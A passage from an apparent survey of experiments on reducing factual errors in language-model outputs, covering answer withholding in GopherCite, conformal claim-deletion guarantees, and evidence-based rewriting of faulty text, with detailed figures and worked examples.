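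The main test uses a third measure, AlignScore, which was not used in training. BART's AlignScore on XSum rose from 61.9 to 86.6, while models that started with higher scores gained less. Training on a single measure was riskier. In one set-up, training GPT-J on SummaC alone lowered its AlignScore from 59.7 to 54.1, whereas using both training measures raised it to about 71. However, AlignScore is not a fully independent check, because it relies on entailment, as SummaC does, and may share some of its errors.

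When asked to compare overall quality, ChatGPT rated the summaries from before this training higher in seven of eight comparisons. This does not contradict the gain in faithfulness, because ChatGPT was judging informativeness and readability as well as accuracy. But its explanations suggest that some of the gain came from the trained models leaving out details, which lowers the risk of an error but also makes a summary less useful.

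### Whether people confirm the gains

None of these three training experiments reports human ratings of accuracy. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge this gap and attribute it to the cost, which they put at about $4 per answer. They scored answers with different models in training and evaluation, but both sets of models used the VeriScore method, so a claim that the method tends to misjudge could count in the trained model's favour both times.

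Human evaluations have given varied results. In the experiment on hospital notes described earlier, clinicians confirmed that training with an error detector reduced mistakes. *R2D2* (Nan, Flores and colleagues, 2022) offers a broader comparison, training a generator both to describe tables and to recognise descriptions in which a program has replaced a name or other entity with a wrong one. Three people rated 200 outputs per dataset, and the table compares their ratings with the results of an automatic entailment measure.

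| Dataset | Faithful by entailment measure, before and after | Faithful by human raters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FeTaQA (questions about tables) | 74.8% → 77.9% | 61.3% → 68.7% |
| ToTTo (descriptions of chosen cells) | 90.3% → 91.3% | 81.0% → 83.2% |
| LogicNLG (inferences from tables) | 84.1% → 85.6% | 40.7% → 41.2% |

On FeTaQA, human evaluation showed a larger improvement than the automatic measure. On LogicNLG it showed almost none, and people accepted fewer than half as many sentences as passed the automatic measure. Nan and colleagues suggest that swapping entities was a poor way to create errors for LogicNLG, because many of its sentences make comparisons that could be true of several entries in a table, so a swapped sentence may still be correct.

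They also tested the measure on FeTaQA's reference answers. It rejected about 14 per cent of the original answers and accepted about 36 per cent of answers with a wrong entity. With error rates that high, a change of one or two points in its score is weak evidence that a generator has become more faithful.

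## Experiments that withhold answers or delete claims

Reranking always releases a draft, even when every draft is bad. A system that can withhold answers is right more often when it does answer, but it also withholds some good answers. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, using DeepMind's question-answering system GopherCite. Human raters approved 80 per cent of its answers to factual questions when it answered all of them, and more than 90 per cent of the answers it gave when it withheld the lowest-scoring 30 per cent.

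### GopherCite's "I don't know"

GopherCite is a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, that supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. It passes the question to Google Search and writes up to 64 answers from the pages it finds. A smaller reward model then scores each answer. Menick and colleagues trained this model on 33,242 pairs of answers to predict which of the two a person preferred and whether each was acceptable. Its input is the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the page. The system returns the answer with the highest score, or "I don't know" if that score is below a fixed threshold.

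Raters approved an answer if it was both *plausible* (a reasonable reply to the question) and *supported* (the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true). The factual questions were queries people had typed into Google, and the explanatory ones came from the internet forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

| | Approved, factual questions | Approved, explanatory questions |
|---|---|---|
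| First answer, no reranking | 50.4% | 46.3% |
| Highest-scoring answer, every question attempted | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Highest-scoring answer, 70% of questions attempted | over 90% | over 80% |

The test sets were small, with 115 factual and 121 explanatory questions. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the second row are about ±6 and ±7 points, and the last row uses only 80 to 85 answers in each column. But people gave all the ratings, so the gains avoid the bias of a classifier grading its own choices. The reward model's score also worked better as a threshold than the probability the generator assigned to its answer.

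The same figures also give the number of good answers withheld. If the last row were exactly 90 and 80 per cent, then out of every 100 factual questions GopherCite would answer 70, 63 of them well, and withhold 17 good answers and 13 bad ones. Out of 100 explanatory questions, it would withhold 11 good answers and 19 bad ones. In the notation used earlier, t is 0.79 and f is 0.35 for factual questions, and 0.84 and 0.42 for explanatory ones. The two pairs are similar, so more good answers are withheld for factual questions mainly because more of those answers were good to begin with.

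### Supported but untrue

GopherCite did much worse on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3 per cent of its answers plausible and supported. When they compared the answers with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect ones, they found only 22.4 per cent truthful, and 22.2 per cent both truthful and informative. At least 36.9 per cent of the answers must therefore have been plausible and supported but untrue.

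GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Some of these errors are hard to avoid because GopherCite has to support its answers with quotes. Few web pages state that Red Bull does not give people wings, so the model has little to quote for a correct answer. Web pages do debunk some misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only a tenth of their brains, and GopherCite could find those pages and answer correctly.

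A stricter threshold would probably not remove such answers. The reward model learned to predict whether raters would judge that a quotation supported an answer, and "wings" does well on that test. TruthfulQA is deliberately difficult, so the 22 per cent figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary questions. The result still shows that a filter can enforce only the standard in its training labels, which here was closer to faithfulness than to factuality.

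### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Withholding a whole answer also discards the correct claims in it, and GopherCite's threshold does not guarantee an error rate on new questions. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) address both problems in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate.

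A language model splits an answer into separate claims, and a scorer gives each claim a number, which should be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a paragraph.

Setting the threshold takes a calibration set of n answers in which someone has labelled every claim as true or false. For each of these answers, the operator finds the lowest threshold that would remove all its false claims, which is the score of the highest-scoring false one. The operator sorts these n thresholds from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

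k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are nine calibration answers and the tolerated error rate is 20 per cent, so k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The nine thresholds, in order, are 0, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.85. The first is 0 because that answer contains no false claims. The filter uses the eighth smallest, 0.62. It might then treat a new answer about the café Cotto as follows.

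| Claim | Score | True? | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotto is a coffee shop | 0.95 | Yes | Keeps |
| It serves English food | 0.88 | Yes | Keeps |
| It costs less than £20 | 0.70 | Yes | Keeps |
| It is in the city centre | 0.58 | No | Deletes |
| It is near The Portland Arms | 0.45 | Yes | Deletes |

The new answer has its own lowest safe threshold, here 0.58, which the operator cannot see. If the new answer comes from the same source as the nine calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The filter lets a false claim through only if the new threshold ranks ninth or tenth, which has a 2 in 10 chance of happening.

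A stricter target needs more calibration data. If the tolerated error rate is 10 per cent, k is 9, so the threshold rises to 0.85 and the filter deletes the price as well. At 5 per cent, k is 10, but there are only nine thresholds, so the filter must delete everything. A 5 per cent target requires at least 19 calibration answers.

### What the guarantee covers

The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim in the filtered answer is true. If no two thresholds are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). An answer counts as a failure if it contains even one false claim, and as a success if it has no claims left.

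The probability is an average over both questions and the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so a particular set can give a threshold that is too lenient or too strict. With a 20 per cent target, the standard deviation of the true success rate across calibration sets is about 12 percentage points for sets of nine answers, 4 points for 100 and 1.3 points for 1,000. Mohri and Hashimoto observed a standard deviation of about 9 points when they repeatedly split 50 answers into a calibration half and a test half, partly because the test halves were small.

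The proof also requires the calibration answers and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from one stream of questions meet this condition, but questions from new users or answers from an updated generator may not.

These experiments count a claim as true if it was labelled true. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. Larger studies have relied on language models to label claims. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to decide whether each medical claim agreed with a reference answer, and language models had also written many of the reference answers. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues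 (2026) used the small model GPT-5-nano. On 200 claims, it agreed with two graduate students 76.5 and 77 per cent of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The model was therefore about as consistent as a person, but a 95 per cent guarantee based on such labels applies to the labels rather than to the truth.

The guarantee holds even for random scores, because the proof uses only the ranking of the thresholds. Suppose every answer contains ten claims, two of them false, and each claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. Deleting every claim that scores below a threshold τ removes both false claims with probability τ², so a success rate of 80 per cent requires τ = 0.89. The filter then deletes 89 per cent of all claims on average, whether true or false. With a perfect scorer, it could delete only the false ones. Both filters satisfy the guarantee, so the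 quality of the scorer affects only how much text survives.

### How much text survives

Mohri and Hashimoto tested a filter that deletes claims from GPT-4's answers. Their best way of scoring a claim was to have GPT-4 write five more answers to the same question and count how many contained it. Before filtering, 25 to 30 per cent of GPT-4's biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80 per cent while keeping around half of the claims. The share of answers with no false claims also rose by about 15 percentage points on questions from Google users, where the filter deleted a quarter of the claims, and by about as much on competition mathematics, where it deleted a tenth. Each test used only 50 questions.

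One of the original biographies listed four men called John Estes. The filter kept only statements about the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. The remaining text was correct, but it no longer showed that the name was ambiguous.

The same method kept far less text in a larger comparison in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The table shows the share of claims each method kept for a given target share of answers with no false claims.

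| Questions | Target | Mohri and Hashimoto's method | Cherian and colleagues' method | Noh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| Medical | 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Medical | 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |
| Biographies | 80% | 2% | 19% | 43% |
| Biographies | 90% | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Biographies | 95% | 1% | 6% | 13% |

All three methods came within about two points of their targets on these two datasets, so they differ mainly in how much they delete. Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept only 2 per cent of the claims in these biographies, compared with about half in the original experiment. The two experiments used different answers and calibration data, and either difference could have a large effect, because the method applies a single threshold to every answer and a few false claims with high scores are enough to raise it.

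Weak scorers are one reason for the heavy losses. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) tested six scorers that use the generator's own word probabilities. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged claims that are false, averaged over all thresholds. For a random scorer, this equals the overall share of false claims. Even the best scorer flagged mostly true claims, reaching 0.36 on Mistral 7B, 0.37 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.24 on Gemma 3 12B, compared with 0.19, 0.17 and 0.14 for random scores.

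Combining scores helps a calibrated filter keep more claims at the same target. Cherian and colleagues combined four scores, choosing the weights that let the most claims through. On medical questions with a 90 per cent target, the combination kept 39 per cent of claims, compared with 24 per cent for the count of repeated answers alone.

Noh and colleagues changed the deletion rule as well as the scorer. Three large language models estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the system takes a weighted average. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies the probabilities together one at a time, stopping before the product falls below a calibrated threshold. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.80, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.73, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps three claims. If the probabilities were accurate and the errors independent,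 the product would be the chance that all the kept claims are true. The rule therefore gets stricter as an answer gets longer, whereas a fixed cut-off does not depend on length. Calibration preserves the guarantee even when the probabilities are wrong. The table does not show how much each change contributed, because the rule, the scorer and the calibration groups all changed together.

### Weaker guarantees that keep more text

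An operator can also keep more text by accepting a weaker guarantee. Cherian and colleagues let the guaranteed probability that an answer contains no unsupported claims vary from answer to answer, aiming to keep at least 70 per cent of the claims in each. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 per cent guarantee required deleting almost the whole answer, but nearly all of it could stay at 63 per cent. The system reports the probability with each answer. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 per cent and closely matched how often the answers were free of unsupported claims.

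The reader then has to decide whether 63 per cent is good enough for advice about a vaccine. Noh and colleagues argue that varying the probability is unsuitable where errors are dangerous. They adjusted a method that does this so that it kept about as many biographical claims as their own method. Of its answers, 72 per cent contained no false claims, compared with 90 per cent for their method.

Another option is to tolerate a few errors. In their main experiment on biographies, Cherian and colleagues allowed up to three false claims per answer, because the scores were too weak to support a useful guarantee of none. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps. For long answers, this is much weaker than requiring every claim to be true. If each of 20 kept claims has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false,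 the expected share is 10 per cent, but only 12 per cent of such answers contain no false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tried guaranteeing that a chosen fraction of the claims was true and found that this saved little text from deletion.

### Averages that hide weak topics

A filter can meet an 80 per cent target on average by succeeding on 95 per cent of answers about one topic and 65 per cent about another. Cherian and colleagues found that, in biographies of 8,516 people, a single threshold was too lenient for those whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, about whom the generator knew less. Rubashevskii and colleagues calibrated one threshold on answers about inventions and landmarks together. The filter matched its target on average but was too strict on inventions and too lenient on landmarks.

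Noh and colleagues divided medical answers by their estimated risk of containing false claims. With a single threshold and an 80 per cent target, the success rate was 84 per cent in the low-risk group but 73 per cent in the high-risk group, where users most needed the filter.

The simplest remedy is to calibrate each group separately, as Noh and colleagues do. Their success rates in the three risk groups were 79, 79 and 80 per cent. Separate calibration needs labelled answers from every group, at least 19 each for a 95 per cent target and far more for a stable threshold. Cherian and colleagues instead fit one threshold function to several features of the question and answer, which lets groups overlap. Their filter met its target for both famous and obscure people, keeping more claims about the famous and fewer about the obscure.

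Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small neural network to predict a suitable threshold from the wording of the question, without using named groups. They divide each claim's score by this prediction, then calibrate a single threshold for the adjusted scores. This brought results for inventions and landmarks closer to the target, but the formal guarantee still applies only to the average over all questions.

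Ye, Pan and Li (2026) point out in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual question without further assumptions. Their system also adjusts its threshold to the question, but it is designed to return a set of answers that includes at least one correct one. It loosens the threshold on hard questions because more candidates have to pass before a correct one is among them, whereas a filter that must remove every false claim has to become stricter on those questions. A system designed for one of these purposes could therefore do harm if used for the other.

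Group guarantees also depend on choosing the right groups. A filter calibrated by medical specialty could still fail for rare diseases within each specialty.

### Deleted steps that break an argument

Judging claims one at a time works reasonably well for biographies, where a birthplace does not depend on a job title, but badly for reasoning, where steps build on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model has to find two unknown coordinates on a straight line. The model's first two steps each derive an expression for the slope, and the third begins "Setting these equal". Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the errors later in the solution, but it also deleted the second step and kept the third. Every remaining step was true, so the filtered answer met the guarantee, but a reader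 could not tell which two expressions the third step set equal.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore count a step as correct only if it follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each step to the earlier ones it depends on. The filter drops steps with poor scores and every step that depends on a dropped one. For each calibration answer, the operator finds the threshold at which the surviving steps stop forming a sound argument. The rest of the calibration works as before.

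On competition mathematics, about 90 per cent of the filtered solutions were sound under this stricter definition, and the filter kept close to 80 per cent of the steps. When 85 per cent of the solutions were sound, it kept nearly 90 per cent. The original method missed its targets under this definition. A simpler fix is to run the original filter and then remove any steps left without support. This produced sound arguments but deleted more than the target required.

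Coherent filtering also helped when GPT had to fill the gaps left by the filter. GPT's solutions initially had an error rate of 28 per cent. With a 5 per cent error target, the rate fell to 10 per cent when GPT completed solutions cut by the coherent filter, but only to 26 per cent when it completed those cut by the original filter. With a 15 per cent target, the rates were 14 and 19 per cent.

The method depends on a usable graph. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical, sometimes with circular dependencies between claims. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) also objects that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. The guarantee can hold even with a bad graph if people label whole filtered arguments for the calibration, but it can fail if the labels assume that the graph is right, as the less laborious labels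 in these experiments did. With those labels, the filter met its targets in mathematics but missed some on a second set of reasoning problems.

### Empty answers

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. A filter that empties half of its answers meets an 80 per cent target if 60 per cent of the others are free of errors. Rubin-Toles and colleagues note that a filter could satisfy the guarantee just by emptying enough answers at random.

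Chen and colleagues studied this problem with generators given a document containing the information needed to answer. They propose reporting the share of answers that still contain at least one claim, and the success rate only among those answers. They also check whether the filtered text contains enough correct information to answer the question. At high targets, filtering left many answers empty and, with every type of scorer they tried, removed a large share of the true claims. GopherCite's results avoid this ambiguity because an "I don't know" lowers the share of questions attempted and does not count as a good answer.

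A filtered answer can also be useless even when some text remains. In the mathematics experiment, with a 10 per cent error target, only 64 per cent of the error-free solutions still contained a correct final answer. The figure was the same for Mohri and Hashimoto's filter and the coherent filter, so keeping the argument coherent did not make a solution more likely to retain the correct final answer.

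A better scorer reduces the loss of true claims, and it need not be large. On biographies, a small entailment classifier that compared each claim with the whole document did at least as well as language models that gave confidence scores. Chen and colleagues report that the language models used more than 100 times as much computation, but their estimates for a single pass imply about 29 times as much for the one that needs the least computation of the three large models they compared. In mathematics, the language models kept more of the true claims than the classifier did.

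No filtering threshold can add information missing from the original answer, so Chen and colleagues also measure how many of the answers that were sufficient before filtering remain sufficient afterwards. This separates information the filter removed from information the generator left out.

### Changed inputs and planted errors

All these guarantees assume that new answers resemble the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by filtering answers from small open models. They calibrated the filter on either 50 GPT-4 answers from Mohri and Hashimoto's study or 50 answers from the same open model. With GPT-4's answers, the success rate often fell below the target, especially at high targets and in mathematics.

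Some of this shortfall may have other causes. People labelled GPT-4's claims and GPT-5-nano labelled the rest, so the standard for judging truth changed along with the generator. A threshold set from fifty answers is also imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 4 points at a 90 per cent target. Still, the failures appeared with three models. Entailment classifiers seemed to withstand the change with Qwen3-4B, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they failed with Llama-3.2-3B.

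In a harsher test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-nano turn true claims into plausible falsehoods and kept only those that the model accepted as something it might have written itself. They then replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims in each test answer with these falsehoods, leaving the calibration data unchanged. The success rate dropped sharply as the proportion of falsehoods rose, and in mathematics it fell quickly even at 10 per cent.

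Even a small proportion of undetected falsehoods does much damage, because a single one spoils the whole answer. The test is severe because it uses errors selected for their plausibility, but a new generator that makes subtler mistakes than the old one would have a similar effect.

Planting errors in the calibration answers as well can restore the guarantee. When falsehoods replaced 25 per cent of the true claims in the test answers, replacing 10 per cent in the calibration answers was not enough. Replacing 25 per cent there brought the success rate back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The scorer still could not distinguish the planted claims from true ones, so the filter could meet its target only by deleting both. An operator would also have to know the proportion of such errors in advance.

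Noh and colleagues tested a milder change, in which the calibration set contained easier medical questions and the test set harder ones. They also tried to correct for this change by resampling the calibration set to match the test set. To guide the resampling, a simple classifier estimates how much more common each kind of question is in the test set, using features such as the answer's length and its consistency with repeated answers. The table gives results for an 80 per cent target.

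| Risk of false claims | Answers without a false claim, uncorrected | Claims kept, uncorrected | Answers without a false claim, corrected | Claims kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68% | 83% | 76% | 72% |
| Medium | 65% | 77% | 84% | 56% |
| High | 77% | 62% | 75% | 67% |

Without the correction, every group fell short. The correction helped the first two groups considerably but deleted more claims, and it left the high-risk group slightly worse off. It requires a sample of the new questions and answers, but no new labels. However, it can adjust only for changes in the mix of cases already in the calibration set. If an updated generator makes a kind of mistake that appears in none of the calibration answers, resampling them cannot reveal it, and the operator has to label new answers.

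## Experiments that rewrite the faulty text

A system that rewrites doubtful text can answer every request and keep the correct parts of each answer, but it can also make correct text wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used one language model to check answers about heart disease and another to rewrite them. The checker still flagged 49 genuine errors in the final answers, including 17 that the rewriting had introduced.

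### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose a generator is right 90 per cent of the time and a checker has t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, as in earlier examples. The system sends flagged outputs to a rewriter, which fixes 60 per cent of the wrong ones and introduces errors into 20 per cent of the correct ones.

| Original output | Checker | Rewriter | Outputs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Not used | 810 |
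| Correct | Flags | Keeps it correct | 72 |
| Correct | Flags | Makes it wrong | 18 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Not used | 30 |
| Wrong | Flags | Fixes it | 42 |
| Wrong | Flags | Leaves it wrong | 28 |

Rewriting the flagged outputs gives readers 924 correct outputs and 76 wrong ones, while withholding them gives readers 810 correct and 30 wrong. Rewriting is therefore better unless an error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a correct output does good.

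If r is the share of flagged errors that the rewriter fixes and d is the share of flagged correct outputs that it damages, accuracy after rewriting is

p + (1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − t)d.

With the rates above, rewriting helps only if the generator is right less than 95.5 per cent of the time. If the generator is right 98 per cent of the time, rewriting would lower accuracy to 96.9 per cent.

Some measures of correction exclude errors that the model introduces. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), for example, scores corrections only where a model has correctly located an error, so the score cannot fall when the model introduces an error into a true sentence.

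### Swapping names and numbers

The most limited editors change only names and quantities. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, a program looks for names, dates and numbers in a summary that do not appear in the article. It creates alternatives by replacing each with an item of the same type from the article, such as one person's name with another's. A classifier scores the alternatives and the original, and the system releases the highest-scoring one. The classifier learned from summaries whose names all appeared in the article, and from copies in which a program had swapped the names.

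The method changed 13.3 per cent of the summaries that BART wrote for XSum. Two experts judged 95 of the changed summaries before and after correction.

| Judgment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Contains information absent from the article | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Misuses information from the article | 1.7% | 29.1% |

The share of faithful summaries rose by 36 points among those the method changed and by about 5 points across all summaries. The method left the rest of each summary unchanged. But it replaced many invented details with real names or numbers in the wrong place. These errors may be harder for a later checker to catch, since entailment classifiers tend to rate text as supported when its words appear in the source.

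The totals do not separate repairs from damage, but the published examples include both. In one example of damage, a summary correctly said that police had arrested three fugitives, a number the article implied but never stated, and the method changed it to two. In another, a summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, which was not in the article, and the method changed it to 39.

### A corrector trained on synthetic errors

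*Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models* (2020) trained BART to rewrite the whole summary. Cao, Dong and colleagues corrupted 30 per cent of 287,227 news summaries by swapping a name, number, date or pronoun. As with DataTuner's value errors, the replacement names and numbers came from the source. BART received the article and the summary, corrupted or not, and learned to produce the original summary. It learned from the uncorrupted summaries to leave correct text alone.

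On new synthetic errors, the corrector restored 62 per cent of 5,780 corrupted summaries to their exact original wording. It also changed 26 per cent of 5,710 clean ones, though some of these changes may have been harmless.

Cao and colleagues then checked the corrector's output by hand on 503 summaries written by real systems. It changed 19 of the 62 wrong summaries and fixed 11, or 18 per cent. It also changed 39 of the 441 correct ones, mostly harmlessly, as when "Slager" became "Michael Slager", but damaged 5, or 1.1 per cent. The number of correct summaries therefore rose from 441 to 447. If these rates held for other generators, the corrector would damage more summaries than it fixed when over 94 per cent were correct to begin with, though counts as small as 11 and 5 make that threshold imprecise.

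The corrector had learned to undo single swaps, but real errors were often more complicated. One summary listed 147 people, including 142 students, as in critical condition after an attack. In fact, 147 people had died and 19 were in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19 but left 142 unchanged, so the new summary listed 19 people, including 142 students, as in critical condition.

### Finding evidence before editing

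Without a source document, an editing system has to find its own evidence. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses the language model PaLM to write questions about each claim in a passage. For every question, the system retrieves five web pages through Google Search, and a ranking model picks the most relevant extract. PaLM then checks whether the passage and the extract give the same answer to the question. If the answers differ, PaLM edits the passage to agree with the extract. The system rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the text.

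In one demonstration, a passage states that a sleeper switches nostrils about every 45 minutes. An article gives the average as 2 hours, so the editor changes only that figure.

People rated the results for three kinds of passage, 150 of each. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor trained on Wikipedia passages. "Text kept" is based on the number of characters changed.

| Passages | Editor | Supported sentences, before and after | Passages with intent preserved | Text kept |
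|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | RARR | 35.4% → 43.4% | 90.0% | 89.6% |
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4% → 48.3% | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| Reasoning | RARR | 24.5% → 31.5% | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5% → 51.7% | 6.0% | 31.0% |
| Dialogue | RARR | 13.2% → 28.3% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2% → 48.7% | 39.7% | 39.4% |

EFEC often shortened a passage to one sentence, which made it easier for the evidence to support everything that remained. A passage can be fully supported without losing so much text. Gao and colleagues edited 30 of the factual answers by hand until the evidence supported every sentence, and kept 88 per cent of the text. RARR kept about as much but left more than half of the sentences unsupported, partly because it tends to leave claims unchanged when it finds no evidence about them.

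These ratings measure support rather than truth, so they do not show how many errors RARR fixed. They do give some indication that it avoids unnecessary edits, since it left unchanged 90 per cent of the factual answers that already had almost complete support. When Gao and colleagues removed the step that checks for disagreement, so that PaLM edited after every search, the system kept less of the text and an automatic measure of support fell from 54.9 to 50.6 per cent.

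Misleading evidence caused some of the bad edits. One passage correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC, but the search found a page about repeats on MeTV, and the editor replaced NBC with MeTV. In another case, RARR corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand.

People did the grading, but PaLM wrote the factual answers and reasoning passages as well as checking and editing them. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that this arrangement can reproduce the model's original bias. Outside evidence helps only if the search is worded neutrally. Gao and colleagues found an article supporting the sentence "California actually produces the most peaches" when they searched for it, but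 a newer article naming South Carolina when they asked which state produces the most.

Evidence also helps more recent models, but does not stop them from editing correct text. In *CLFEC*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in Chinese professional writing. Retrieved evidence raised GLM-4.7's F1 for correcting factual errors from 30 to 63 per cent and Kimi-K2.5's from 23 to 61 per cent. Yet with retrieval, GLM-4.7 made 0.68 edits per 100 characters in texts with factual errors and still made 0.43 in texts with no errors, which is about two needless edits in a paragraph of average length. These edits were often stylistic, and the models justified them by calling the new wording more formal or standard.

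### Correct claims lost in rewriting

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger losses of correct text. Its system splits an answer into claims, retrieves web pages for each, and uses the pages that support or contradict a claim to estimate the probability that it is true. A language model then rewrites the answer, using a list of the claims whose probability is 50 per cent or lower and the evidence about the false ones.

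People assessed 30 rewritten answers that had originally contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. The rewriting corrected 67.4 per cent of the wrong claims, but it fully preserved only 60.9 per cent of the correct ones, and 27.7 per cent were lost entirely. The average answer therefore had about 1.6 errors fixed and 1.2 correct claims lost. The rewriter may have left out a lost claim rather than made it false.

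The automatic results look much better. With Llama-3.3-70B, the share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 78 to 97 per cent on the main benchmark. But this measure doesn't count claims lost in rewriting, and the same model checked, rewrote and graded the text, so any error it tends to miss could pass all three stages.

A test on 100 true claims shows the damage more clearly. Each claim came with both supporting and conflicting evidence, and the system should have left it alone. A separate model, DeepSeek-3.2, judged that the meaning survived in 87 per cent of cases when Mixtral ran the system, 78 per cent with Granite and 60 per cent with Llama. The system also barely improved answers to history questions that were already about 89 per cent accurate, and several competing methods made those answers worse.

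*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared rewriting with deletion on the same 916 answers, all flagged by a detector. Qwen-2.5-32B checked each claim against the source document, and the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B rewrote the doubtful ones. The system accepted a rewrite only if it contained no new names or numbers and passed a second check. Otherwise it tried a passage from the source, and deleted the claim if that also failed. The table gives the verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B, which was not used for checking or editing.

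| Treatment of flagged claims | Claims kept | Answers judged to contain an unsupported statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text, or delete | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite, replace or delete | 79.3% | 70.5% |

One answer said that a woman had been arrested on 26 March and could face 15 years in prison. The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting kept the prison term. However, a claim counted as kept is not always useful. In another answer, the system replaced a statement about a restaurant's ambience with one about its menu, and this still counted as keeping the claim.

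Although the system could rewrite claims, it deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 it had flagged. Many of the flags were probably mistaken. Among the claims that Mulakkayala and colleagues could match with human annotations, the checker caught 86 per cent of the unsupported ones, but only 40 per cent of its flags were right. The system therefore edited 83.5 per cent of the 176 answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong.

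It is unclear how much this harmed them, because only language models graded the results, and Llama had judged 78 per cent of those 176 answers faulty before any editing. The measured benefit of rewriting also varied with the judge. The share of faulty answers fell by 28 percentage points according to the Qwen model that had also done the checking, 21 according to Llama and 1.5 according to Gemma. All three ranked the treatments in the same order, which is stronger evidence than any of the individual percentages.

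A weak rewriter can introduce new errors even when the checker is right. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), researchers gave each model a list of its own errors. Most models removed more errors than they added, but Llama-3.2-3B added new contradictions at about twice the rate of the others.

### The cardiology answers

The study by Masimov and colleagues is unusual because people examined every claim that the checker initially refuted. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines without seeing the guidelines. The checker, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims, compared each general medical claim with five retrieved passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix any refuted claims, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new version. These steps repeated until no claim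 was refuted or the answer had been rewritten three times. The experiment was run three times with each of four retrieval methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

Of the 606 claims the checker refuted in its first pass, 284 were genuine errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, 50 had support from other medical sources, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. After merging repeated claims, Masimov and colleagues had 59 distinct errors, all confirmed by a practising internist, and 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly refuted. The table shows what happened to both groups.

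| Outcome | 59 genuine errors | 75 claims refuted by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a more defensible claim | 8 | 17 |
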